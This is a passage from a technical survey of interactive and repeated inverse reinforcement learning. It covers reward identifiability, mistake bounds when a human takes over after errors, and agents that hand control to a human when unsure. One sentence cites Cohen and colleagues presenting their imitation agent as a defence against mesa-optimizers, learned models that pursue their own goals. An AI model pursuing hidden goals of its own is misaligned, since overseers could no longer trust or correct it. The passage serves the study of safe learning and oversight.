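2. The human works out the best response to $\mu$.
3. Both act until the episode ends. The agent then sees either the human's whole policy or only the path they took.
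4. The agent revises its estimate of the reward function and picks its next policy.

Once the agent has committed, the human can treat it as part of the environment. If the human picks action $b$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$P_\mu(s'\mid s,b) = \sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

This is an ordinary decision process with a single decision maker, so the agent can treat the human's response like any other demonstration and apply Ng and Russell's inequalities to it. A different $\mu$ in the next episode changes the dynamics but not the reward function, whereas a chance handover changes both.

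### A response that fits only one reward function

Kleine Büning and colleagues consider a case where the human responds optimally, the reward depends only on the state, and the agent can induce any transition probabilities through its choice of policy. They prove that some agent policy then has an optimal response that fits only the true reward function, up to scale and an added constant, except for constant reward functions, which fit any response. If the agent sees the whole response, one episode is enough to identify the reward function to this extent.

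The proof amounts to offering the human carefully chosen gambles. For example, the sea-lover's rewards are 0 on the main road, −1 in the lane and 3 at the sea, so this person values the main road exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the lane and a 1/4 chance of the sea. An agent that knew this trade-off, and that the person prefers the sea to the lane, would know the whole reward function up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

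The agent follows the proof's construction and gives the human two options in every place. One is a shuffle, which leads to each of the three places with probability 1/3, so its expected reward is 2/3. The other option depends on where the human is.

| Human's location | Chances of main road, lane, sea under the alternative | Sea-lover's expected reward from the alternative | What choosing the shuffle implies |
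|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 2/3, 1/12, 1/4 | 2/3 | 3R(lane) + R(sea) ≥ 4R(main road) |
| Lane | 0, 7/12, 5/12 | 2/3 | 3R(lane) + R(sea) ≤ 4R(main road) |
| Sea | 3/7, 4/7, 0 | −4/7 | 7R(sea) ≥ 2R(main road) + 5R(lane) |

If the human always picks the shuffle, the first two inequalities combine into an equation that gives the trade-off the agent was trying to learn. The third inequality then implies that the sea is at least as good as the lane.

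However, the sea-lover is indifferent on the main road and in the lane, so they could pick the alternative instead. If they pick the shuffle on the main road and the alternative in the lane, both choices give the agent the same inequality, and it can't derive an equation from them. With ten states there are nine such ties, and only 2 of the 512 ways of breaking them determine the reward function.

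The agent can avoid this tie by making each alternative slightly worse for the sea-lover, who then strictly prefers the shuffle. The agent then learns the trade-off to within a narrow range instead of exactly. Ties cause a similar problem in competitive games. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a leader raises its payoff from 2 to 3.5 by committing to a coin flip that leaves the follower indifferent. This result depends on the convention that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

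A bigger problem is that the agent must already know the trade-off to construct these gambles. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but that policy depends on the unknown reward function. The agent can still use the construction to test a guess, by playing the policy that would be suitable if the guess were correct. A wrong guess always fails this test, but a correct one can also fail if the human breaks the ties the wrong way.

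### Why this doesn't contradict potential shaping

On the original roads, the sea-lover's and lane-lover's rewards differ only by potential shaping, and no rule for switching control between a driver and an agent with the same actions can distinguish them. The gambles make it possible to distinguish the two rewards because they change where the lane leads.

On the original roads, the lane always leads to the sea, so the shaping term looks like a fixed reward for being in the lane. Once the lane can lead elsewhere, the term has to depend on the destination. It adds 4 for a move from the lane to the sea and 0 for a move from the lane to the main road. A person with these rewards would behave just like the sea-lover whatever the agent did. The lane-lover gets 3 in the lane regardless of what comes next, and so would behave differently from the sea-lover under some agent policies.

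Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that every state has one fixed reward, which rules out, for example, a person who enjoys arriving at the sea but not sitting there.

The agent doesn't need such finely tuned gambles if the human is noisily rational. If the agent knows how noisy the human is, Cao and colleagues' theorem about two sets of dynamics applies directly to the human's full responses to two sufficiently different agent policies, even if the reward also depends on the human's action.

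### Searching for the right gamble

Amin and Singh had already shown in 2016 how to find the trade-offs without knowing them in advance. In their setup, an experimenter can put a human who acts optimally into any environment, but doesn't take part in the task.

The search starts with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the human either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Each experiment tests all pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. Then, in every other state, the experimenter offers the human a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds after each response. For the sea-lover on the main road, the odds would approach a 3/4 chance of the lane. With 100 states, about twenty experiments determine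 every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An agent that could induce any transitions could use its own policies to run the same search. The reward function is therefore quick to find, as well as identifiable in principle under Kleine Büning and colleagues' assumptions.

Few agents have that much power, so Amin and Singh also tested an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. Before each experiment, their program looks for the maze that is guaranteed to remove the most volume from the feasible set, whatever the human does. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. With a single maze, the error never got below 5.

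### Learning while getting the job done

An experimenter can spend every episode on finding things out, but the agent that unlocks doors is also supposed to help. Kleine Büning and colleagues' main algorithm always acts on its current best guess. It scales reward functions so that their values are non-negative and add up to one, and keeps a list of the inequalities that past responses imply. In each episode it

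- draws a random direction and uses linear programming to find the feasible reward function that lies furthest in that direction,
- works out the best joint policy for human and agent under that reward function,
- commits to the agent's half, and
- adds the inequalities from the human's response to the list.

The agent can safely commit to its half of a joint policy, because an optimal human with the same reward function will respond with a policy at least as good as the other half.

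Average regret provably goes to zero under two conditions. First, whenever a wrong guess about the human's values would lead to a worse joint policy, the human must have at least one optimal response that would have been a mistake if the guess were right. Second, the human must break ties between optimal responses at random, so that this response eventually occurs.

The first condition can easily fail. Suppose the agent can unlock only one of two doors at a time, and the human values the east room at 2, the west room at 1 and the hallway at 0. If the agent guesses that the human wants the west room, it unlocks the west door and the human goes in, as someone who preferred the west room would. The same happens with the east door. Neither response rules out either guess, so the algorithm keeps picking each door half the time, and average regret never falls to zero. Unlocking a random door at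 each step would reveal which room the human prefers, because the human would only ever try the east door. But that policy isn't the best one under either guess, so the algorithm never tries it.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only how much reward is earned. Once every remaining guess leads the agent to act correctly, it has no regret left and may never learn which guess is true. Kleine Büning and colleagues also leave open how fast the regret falls. Bergerault and colleagues proved a rate for the ranger and the poacher, but it covers only one-shot games, and they list games with many steps as an open problem.

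If the human is noisily rational, the agent instead maintains a probability distribution over reward functions and over $\beta$, the human's reliability. Choosing a policy is also harder in this case, even when the agent knows the reward. Suppose the human can head for a prize worth 3 or for a locked box worth 1, which only the agent can open. With $\beta = 1$, if the agent commits to opening the box, the human goes there 12% of the time and the average reward is 2.76. If the agent commits to leaving it locked, the human goes there 5% of the time and the average reward is 2.86. But once the human is at the box, opening it is better. No single commitment is best from every starting point, and the agent's algorithm for this case is approximate.

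### Maze-Maker

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested both versions on a game called Maze-Maker. A cart starts in the middle of a 7 by 7 grid that contains three prizes, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once collected. With 49 squares and eight combinations of remaining prizes, the game has 392 states. At each step the agent unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the human tries to move it through one of them. Only the human knows where the prizes are. They also used randomly generated problems with 200 states and four actions for each party.

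The baseline was ordinary IRL on responses to one randomly chosen agent policy that never changed. In the first experiment, the human was optimal and the agent could see the human's whole policy. The interactive algorithm had much lower regret than the baseline after only a few episodes, averaged over 5 runs. In the second experiment, averaged over 10 runs, the human was noisily rational with $\beta = 10$, which the agent didn't know, and the agent saw only the paths taken. Seeing more paths under the fixed policy helped, though considerably less than seeing paths under new policies.

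The experiments had no human participants; a program computed every response from the true reward function and the agent's exact policy. They therefore test the inference under the assumed model of the human, but do not test whether that model is accurate. The baseline never varied the agent's policy, so the results show that varying it helps, but not that choosing policies cleverly works better than changing them at random.

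### Choosing environments cleverly or at random

Later work made that comparison, with the agent outside the task again. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics $T$ in which the human next demonstrates the task. It picks

$$\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^\pi_{R,T}\big],$$

where the average is over the reward functions it still considers plausible. In words, it looks for the environment where even its best policy is likely to fall furthest short of what someone who knew the reward would achieve. This steers it away from uncertainty that would never affect what it should do.

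In a maze with three goals and some lava, three well-chosen layouts were enough to locate all the goals. A fixed layout revealed only the nearest goal, and random layouts missed some. The benefit was less consistent on four continuous control tasks. The table gives returns in unseen test environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
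|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Learning from several environments gave better results than learning from one in nearly every case, but selecting those environments strategically improved on random selection in only two tasks. On Swimmer, behaviour cloning (supervised copying of the demonstrator's actions) scored 130 without learning a reward function.

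The method for these larger tasks also models potential shaping. It fits one reward for each state, shared by all environments, and a separate shaping term for each environment, then discards the shaping terms. This only makes sense if the human's real reward depends on the state alone.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the missing theory for a noisily rational human of known reliability. Their learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly chooses the environment it expects to be most informative about what is still uncertain. They prove that regret in the worst available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the initial phase, the bound doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

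In simulations with 100 mazes, a version that skipped the initial phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The proof doesn't cover that version. When all the environments revealed the same things about the reward, choosing between them made no difference.

The learner often chose mazes in which the human couldn't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as uninformative, but how informative a maze is depends on how the human chooses. A noisily rational human who wanders evenly through an open maze reveals that the reachable squares are all worth the same. An optimal human in the same maze would be indifferent between all routes, so the learner would learn nothing from a single walk.

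### Partly aligned interests

The human and the agent don't always have the same goals. A car and a pedestrian at a crossing both need to avoid a collision, but each also has its own destination. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends interactive IRL to such cases with two nested loops. The inner loop finds the human reward function that best explains the behaviour seen so far. The outer loop uses that estimate to adjust the agent's policy so that it earns more of the agent's own reward. The new policy produces new behaviour, which the inner loop then uses to update its estimate.

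The outer loop provably converges, in the sense that the average squared gradient shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of iterations, so further small adjustments eventually stop helping. This doesn't mean that the agent has found the human's reward function, and the method doesn't choose policies for how much they would reveal about it.

In a simulated task where a robot and a human move around each other, the robot scored −21.1, close to the −20.2 it could achieve when both reward functions were known. Kleine Büning and colleagues' method, which assumes a shared reward function, scored −54.2. On a fully cooperative task in the video game StarCraft II, where that assumption is true, the two methods did about equally well. Assuming a common goal can therefore hurt performance when the human and the agent have different goals.

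### What the human has to see and the agent has to control

All the interactive IRL theory above requires the human to know the agent's policy before acting. In Maze-Maker, that policy amounts to a map of open doors, which a person could probably read, although the map can change each time the cart collects a prize. A policy for a household robot would be much harder to convey. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave to future work the case where the human sees only the agent's actions.

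If the person misunderstands the agent's policy, the agent can permanently rule out the true reward function. Suppose the agent has committed to unlocking only the west door, but the person thinks it unlocks a door at random and keeps trying the east one. The agent wrongly concludes that the person likes the west room no more than the hallway, and it can't correct this later because the algorithm treats each response as a hard constraint. An agent that is wrong about the environment can make the same kind of mistake. If a door jams and only the person knows, the agent sees the person avoid it and infers that they dislike the room behind it. These mistakes do less damage in the version for noisily rational humans, which only makes reward functions less probable and never excludes them.

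The human must also treat each episode as if the agent weren't going to learn from it. A person who knew the agent was learning might refuse to enter the west room to teach it about their values, as humans can in the assistance games of cooperative IRL.

The agent's power over transitions is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If its actions have no effect on where the human's actions lead, the problem reduces to passive observation. If it has partial control, its available policies act like a limited set of environments. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's regret when it later has to act in an environment outside that set. One part of the bound shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no environment in the set reveals, and no number of demonstrations reduces it. For example, an agent that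 can only open doors may learn which rooms a person likes, but not whether they would rather be outside.

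## Human takeover after the agent's mistakes

In interactive IRL the human acts in every episode, but most people who want help would rather step in only when the agent makes a mistake. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) works out how often people would have to step in.

Their agent faces a series of tasks. Each task has its own dynamics and its own task reward $R$, and the agent knows both. The human also cares about things that stay the same from task to task, represented by a reward function $\theta$ that the agent doesn't know. In a parking task, for example, $R$ might reward getting the car into the space, while $\theta$ covers not boxing in the neighbours. The human wants to maximise $\theta + R$. Each round goes like this:

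1. A task arrives. The agent has no say in which, and the proofs allow an adversary to choose.
2. The agent proposes a policy.
3. The human works out how far the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. If the shortfall is within a tolerance $\epsilon$, the human does nothing.
4. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the human demonstrates an optimal policy. The agent sees what share of the time that policy spends in each state.

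An agent that watched the human do every task would see all of these demonstrations and more, but repeated IRL saves the human effort. The human's verdict also shows whether the shortfall was above or below $\epsilon$, whereas an optimal human's choices alone don't reveal magnitudes.

### Cutting through the centre

Suppose a cart can spend its time in a hall, a garden or a kitchen. Adding the same constant to every value in $\theta$ doesn't change any choice here, so we can set the hall's value to 0. The person's values for the garden and the kitchen are unknown numbers between −1 and 1, so the possible values of $\theta$ fill a square, and the number of unknowns is $d = 2$.

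The agent draws the smallest ellipse around the candidates and acts as if its centre $c$ were the true $\theta$. Let $x$ be the shares of time that the agent's policy spends in each place, and $x^*$ the shares under the human's policy. If the human objects, then $(\theta+R)\cdot(x^*-x) > \epsilon$. The agent preferred its own policy under $c$, so $(c+R)\cdot(x^*-x) \le 0$. Subtracting one from the other removes the task reward:

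$$(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon.$$

The true $\theta$ therefore lies on a known side of a line through the centre. The agent discards the other half of the ellipse, draws the smallest ellipse around the remaining half, and acts on the new centre. With more than two unknowns, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid and the line becomes a plane.

Suppose the person values the garden at −0.6, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The agent starts with a circle of candidates centred on zero. A task gives a reward of 0.2 for being in the garden and 0 for being in the hall, so the agent goes to the garden. Being there is worth −0.4 to the person, so they take over and stay in the hall. The agent discards every candidate in which the garden's value is above 0, and its new estimate for the garden is −0.47. If a later task gives a reward of 0.55 for the garden, the agent goes there again. The person prefers the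 hall by only 0.05, which is less than $\epsilon$, so they don't take over.

The agent could have learned more from that correction. The person objected to a shortfall of more than 0.1, which puts the garden below −0.3, but the algorithm only uses the fact that the garden is below 0. That cuts the ellipse in half, which is enough for the proof.

Each cut multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume can't shrink forever, because no cut removes a candidate whose values are all within $\epsilon/2$ of the true ones. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible final volume gives

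$$\text{mistakes} \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

For $d = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this limit is $12 \times 4.04$, or about 48 mistakes. The proof assumes that each cut removes 15% of the area, but in two dimensions a cut removes 23%, which lowers the limit to 30. Neither limit depends on the number of tasks.

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes. The adversary goes through the unknowns one by one and sets the task reward so that the agent, given everything it has learned, can only guess the right choice and is wrong about half the time. Each answer only halves the agent's uncertainty about that unknown. In the small example, this argument guarantees just one expected mistake, far below 48.

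### When the agent picks the tasks

If the agent can design the tasks, it needs far fewer demonstrations. It sets up a building where a person who starts in the garden or the kitchen can either stay there or move permanently to the hall. It then adds a reward to each room. A person who values the garden at −0.6 leaves it when the added reward is 0.5 and stays when it is 0.75. From those two choices, the agent can infer that the garden's value lies between −0.75 and −0.5.

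The agent learns the answer to this question for every room from each demonstration, so it can run a binary search on all of them in parallel. Four demonstrations determine every value to within 1/16, however many rooms there are. In general, the number of demonstrations needed is of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and does not depend on $d$.

Amin and Singh's earlier search did the same with gambles, by changing only the dynamics. Gambles can show only how the person's likes and dislikes compare with one another. Payments can also show how large they are in points, if the person cares about the agent's points at a known rate. Here, they show that the garden is as bad for this person as losing 0.6 points.

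### Few mistakes don't mean the reward is known

Suppose instead that the same task arrives every day. After one correction, the agent can copy the demonstration forever, so it makes no more mistakes and learns nothing more about $\theta$. If no task involves the kitchen, the agent may know nothing about the person's preferences for the kitchen.

A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't determine when they will happen. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) give an example in which a learner must produce new members of an unknown set, which is one of two candidates. If the candidates share a million members, the learner can be right a million times before it makes its only mistake. Similarly, an agent might work for ten years without a mistake before it gets its first kitchen task.

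Amin and colleagues prove that if the agent reaches a point where no possible task could lead it into a mistake, its estimate of every value in $\theta$ is accurate to within $\epsilon$. But the agent can't make sure it reaches that point while somebody else picks the tasks.

They also consider an agent that can set the task reward but can't change the environment. It can set $R = -c$, which cancels its own estimate. If the estimate is right, every policy is then equally good, and if it is wrong, some policies are better than others. How much this reveals depends on how varied the available policies are. Amin and colleagues write each policy's shares of time as a column of a matrix, subtract the average column, and call the $d$-th largest singular value the "spread". It measures how much the policies differ in the direction in which they differ least. With $K$ policies, after a number of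 tasks of order $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, the error in each value is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}}.$$

If the cart can spend all its time in the hall, all in the garden or all in the kitchen, the spread is 0.58, and the error is at most 0.17 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the only alternatives to the hall are a route that splits its time equally between garden and kitchen and one that spends 40% in the garden and 60% in the kitchen, the spread drops to 0.10. The bound on the error then rises to 1, which is no better than guessing 0 for everything. The agent can learn from the person's choices how they feel about the garden and kitchen together, but little about how their feelings about the two differ.

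Even a large spread isn't quite enough. When $R = -c$, the agent rates all policies equally, and it has to pick a bad one to receive a correction. The theorem guarantees only that some way of breaking these ties works.

### Taking over where the agent went wrong

People usually see a single run, not the whole policy. A bad policy can earn a high reward by luck, so they can't tell from one run's total reward whether the policy is good. In the single-run version of repeated IRL, the human therefore judges each action. An action is an error if taking it and then continuing optimally would lose more than $\epsilon$ compared with the best action. The human takes over in the state where the agent made the error and acts optimally for a fixed number of steps (96 if $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$).

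Having the human restart the task from the beginning would introduce a selection bias. Suppose the cart depends on a lift that works half the time. If the lift works, the cart earns 10 points for getting upstairs and can then take either a corridor worth 2 points or one worth nothing. If the lift fails, the cart earns nothing that day. The agent always picks the worthless corridor.

The human can only catch this error on days when the lift works, and on those days the agent scores 10. A human who started again from the ground floor would average 6, because half the time the lift would fail and the human wouldn't reach the corridors. An agent that compared these results would conclude that its own behaviour was better by the human's standards, and it could discard the true reward function. If the human takes over at the corridors instead, the human scores 12 to the agent's 10, and the difference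 comes from the choice that the agent got wrong.

Taking over after a mistake also shows how the human acts in a wider range of states, since the agent may have reached a state that the human would never have reached alone. In such states, repeated IRL can reveal more about the reward than watching the human do the same tasks. The human expects to keep control after taking over, so their actions have the same consequences as they would if the human were acting alone.

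Each takeover shows the agent a single run, which is a noisy sample of the human's policy, so the agent averages a batch of order $1/\epsilon^2$ takeovers before it makes each cut. Ignoring logarithms, this raises the limit on mistakes to order $d^2/\epsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the limit. When the human demonstrates whole policies, halving the tolerance adds only about eight mistakes to the limit for $d = 2$.

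All this assumes that the human reacts immediately. *DISEIL* (2026) points out that a late takeover may teach the learner to recover from a mistake but not to avoid it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) gives the example of an expert who intervenes just before a robot hits a tree.

### Does the human have to notice?

In repeated IRL, the human has to judge the agent as well as demonstrate. Amin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the human only has to say whether a policy was suboptimal, not by how much. They add that a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the human doesn't realise it was suboptimal.

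The second reply works if the aim is to avoid surprising people, but it is weaker if the aim is to learn what they value. Someone who doesn't notice that the cart scratched the back of a vase may still mind a great deal when they find out.

The bound also counts only corrections, not inspections. The human has to check the agent's policy in every task, including the thousands in which nothing is wrong. Amin and colleagues point out that the human can stop checking once the agent has identified $\theta$, but that may never happen if the agent doesn't choose the tasks.

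If the human raises a false alarm by objecting to a good policy, the cut still keeps the true $\theta$ as long as the human then demonstrates an optimal policy. But if the demonstration is worse than what the agent proposed, the cut can permanently remove the true $\theta$.

Later work shows that an agent can do without the human's verdict if it gets a demonstration every time. In Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, the learner answers a question, then sees one correct answer. Nobody tells it whether its own answer was also correct. It starts with $N$ candidate reward functions, each with a weight of 1, and in every round it

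- gives the answer that the greatest total weight of candidates accepts,
- deletes the candidates that reject the demonstrated answer, and
- doubles the weight of those that accept the demonstrated answer but reject its own.

The learner's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrated one, so the deletions remove at least as much weight as the doubling adds, and the total never exceeds $N$. The true reward function's weight doubles with every mistake, so there can be at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, which means at most 19 for a million candidates. The learner never finds out in which rounds it made them. A plain majority vote without the doubling can make a number of mistakes proportional to $N$.

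This guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) shows that otherwise, the learner's excess mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with only three candidates, unless the learner gets the verdict, in which case they grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A human who notices errors is therefore most useful when the agent's model of the human's values is wrong.

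### Closing the gap, and what the new bounds leave open

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends the weighted vote from finite lists to continuous families of reward functions. An action is now acceptable under a candidate reward function if it scores close enough to the best action. The learner sees a demonstration in every round, but the argument only uses the rounds where the learner makes a mistake, so it also applies to repeated IRL.

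Suppose the candidates lie on a grid with spacing $\epsilon/2$, and a policy counts as acceptable under a candidate if its shortfall, computed with that candidate, is at most $\epsilon/2$. There are then $(4/\epsilon)^d$ candidates and at most $d\log_2(4/\epsilon)$ mistakes. This mistake bound matches the order of the 2017 lower bound. For $d = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, there are 1,600 candidates and at most 10 mistakes, down from 48. The drawback is computation, since a grid for 20 unknowns would have about $10^{32}$ candidates. The winning policy also needn't be optimal under any single reward function, so the agent can do well without estimating the human's values.

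Other researchers have bounded the total reward lost instead of the number of mistakes. In the standard example, a medical resident recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior physician chooses. The physician weighs $d$ attributes of each treatment, such as effectiveness and side effects, but never explains the weights. For years, the total loss of the best efficient methods grew with the logarithm of the number of patients. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient method whose total loss is at most proportional to $d$, however many patients there are. Cogentic, an AI system for mathematical research, found the main result with no human help beyond the initial prompt.

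This result requires only that the physician do at least as well as the resident in each case, by the physician's own criterion. A human who takes over from an agent can meet this condition much more easily than Amin and colleagues' requirement that demonstrations be optimal.

A month later, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) lowered the limit to $13\sqrt d$ in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. This limit applies when the weights and the treatments are vectors of length at most 1. No method can guarantee a limit that grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, because an adversary can make the resident guess about each attribute in turn.

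A learner can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a finite total loss, provided the mistakes become small enough. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, does not claim otherwise. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves that the number of mistakes is finite when the options are whole-number quantities within fixed limits and there is always a single best option. Kitaoka's learner updates only after a mistake, so the human could stay silent the rest of the time without affecting what it learns.

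Cai and colleagues note that the resident can recommend about as well as the physician without ever identifying the weights the physician gives each attribute. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm does estimate these weights, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate improves. It guarantees only that the estimate stays within 1.46 of the true weights, and the initial guess, zero for every attribute, is already within 1.

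## Agents that ask for a takeover when unsure

In repeated IRL, the human has to check the agent's work on every task, even when nothing is wrong. An agent that can tell when it is unsure could spare the human most of this effort by asking for a takeover at those moments and acting alone otherwise. The agent share then rises towards 1 as the agent learns. Some variants of DAgger work like this, but in tasks that restart after a failure. Guarantees are harder to give for an agent that gets only one attempt.

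### Copying what every leading model allows

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that learns to imitate a human in a world that never resets. Earlier theory covered only worlds that restart, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. Their agent begins with a list of models of the human. Each model gives a probability for every action, based on everything that has happened so far. At each step the agent

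1. updates the probability of each model, using only the steps on which the human acted,
2. ranks the models and keeps the leading ones (a model stays if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it),
3. gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and
4. picks an action with those probabilities, or hands control to the human for that step with whatever probability is left over.

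Suppose a cart reaches a fork where the human takes either a corridor or a detour, and two models are in the lead.

| | Corridor | Detour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The agent takes the corridor with probability 0.6 and the detour with probability 0.1, and hands over control with the remaining probability of 0.3. The more the models disagree, the more often it asks. It doesn't ask just because the choice of route is random. If both models gave each route a probability of 0.5, the lower values would add up to 1, leaving no probability of asking. The agent therefore wouldn't keep asking for demonstrations from the jail in Bajgar and colleagues' grid world.

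As long as the true model is among the leaders, the agent is never more likely to take an action on its own than the human is to take it. A bad model among the leaders can make an action less likely but not more likely. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post that announced the paper, Cohen and colleagues present this as a defence against "mesa-optimizers", learned models that pursue their own goals.

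Suppose both models start equally likely, A is right, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The agent needs about 14 human choices on average to drop B, which takes nearly 50 steps. From then on it copies A and never asks again. But if the human takes the detour the first three times, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the agent drops A instead. It learns only from the human's choices, so it never discovers this error. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most $\alpha$ divided by that model's starting probability, which is 10% here. A smaller $\alpha$ lowers this risk but makes the agent ask more often.

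### How often it asks and what can still go wrong

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the agent hands over control at step $t$, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $w$ the starting probability of the true model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The agent might keep asking forever, but it has to ask less and less often, because otherwise the sum would be infinite. The bound is very loose. At the fork it is 960,000, so the agent could ask at each of the first 960,000 steps without exceeding it, although about 14 requests are enough.

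Cohen and colleagues prove the same bound with squares instead of cubes for a passive observer who applies the same rule but sees the human act at every step. The agent sees the human act only with probability $\theta_t$, so each squared term is weighted by $\theta_t$, which supplies the third factor. Over $T$ steps, the bounds allow the total disagreement between leading models to grow like $T^{2/3}$ for the agent, but only like $\sqrt T$ for the observer.

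Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of events that the human would be unlikely to cause. If A is right, the cart takes the detour with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, counting the human's takeovers, compared with 0.1 for the human alone. In general, asking with probability $\theta$ raises the probability of an action by a factor of at most $1+\theta$. These factors multiply over a long run, so unlikely events stay unlikely only if the agent soon asks less often.

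Suppose the human would cause some bad event within $T$ steps with a very small probability $p$, and write $s$ for the right-hand side of the bound above. The probability that the event happens under the agent, with the true model among the leaders throughout, is then at most about

$$\frac{T^2 s}{(\ln(1/p))^3}.$$

This bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. For a thousand steps at forks like this one, it is below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-4280}$. The guarantee is more useful for things the human would never do, because the agent will never do them either while the true model is among the leaders.

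The theorem holds without resets and with hardly any assumptions about the world, except that the world and the human must respond to an action in the same way whoever took it. A change in who acts therefore can't provide information by changing an action's consequences. The agent doesn't gain much coverage either, because it stays close to what the human would have done. It learns a policy, and its models of the human needn't contain a reward function.

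In a small simulation, the agent stood in for a travel agency employee who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It had 531,441 models of the employee. A client left as soon as the recommendations were clearly inconsistent with their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, a client needed a restaurant about 12,000 times, and the agent asked the employee about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

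### Planning for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can do better than the human because it receives a reward at every step, whereas an imitator aims only to match the human. The agent keeps models of both the world and the human. When it plans, it takes the most probable world models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%, and looks for the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

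To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the human according to their current probabilities, and calculates how much that human would earn in that world. It hands over control if this amount exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero. For example, suppose values run from 0 to 1, the agent's worst case is 0.5, the human would earn 0.8 in the drawn world, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.3/2 = 0.15.

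This pessimism makes the agent wary of anything that has never happened before. For any such event that isn't too hard to recognise, the agent has a doomsday model that agrees with the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience before the event counts no more against the doomsday model than against the true one. An agent that takes the doomsday model into account won't cause the event, because either another action looks better or its worst case is zero reward and it defers to the human.

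The chance that the agent causes the event anyway is at most the share of belief it ignores, divided by the doomsday model's starting probability. If that starting probability is one in a million, the agent must ignore less than a hundred-millionth of its belief to guarantee that the chance stays below 1%.

In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the human's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. They also show that the agent can outperform the human. If the human flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time, whereas an imitator would learn to flip the coin. The agent uses the human's choices to estimate how much more reward the human might earn. It doesn't have to infer the reward from those choices, because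 it already observes the reward.

### When only the human knows the reward

Suppose one of two buttons gives the agent a point at every step, while the other leads to a trap where it can never get another point. If the agent can't tell which button is which, any strategy fails in one of the two possible worlds. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example like this to explain why the agent needs outside knowledge. A human who knows which button is safe can supply that knowledge by pressing it once.

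*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) had earlier studied a harder version, in which the agent can't see the rewards. The agent knows neither the reward function nor how the world works, while the human, or "advisor", knows both. At any step the agent can delegate, which means the human picks the action and the agent sees it.

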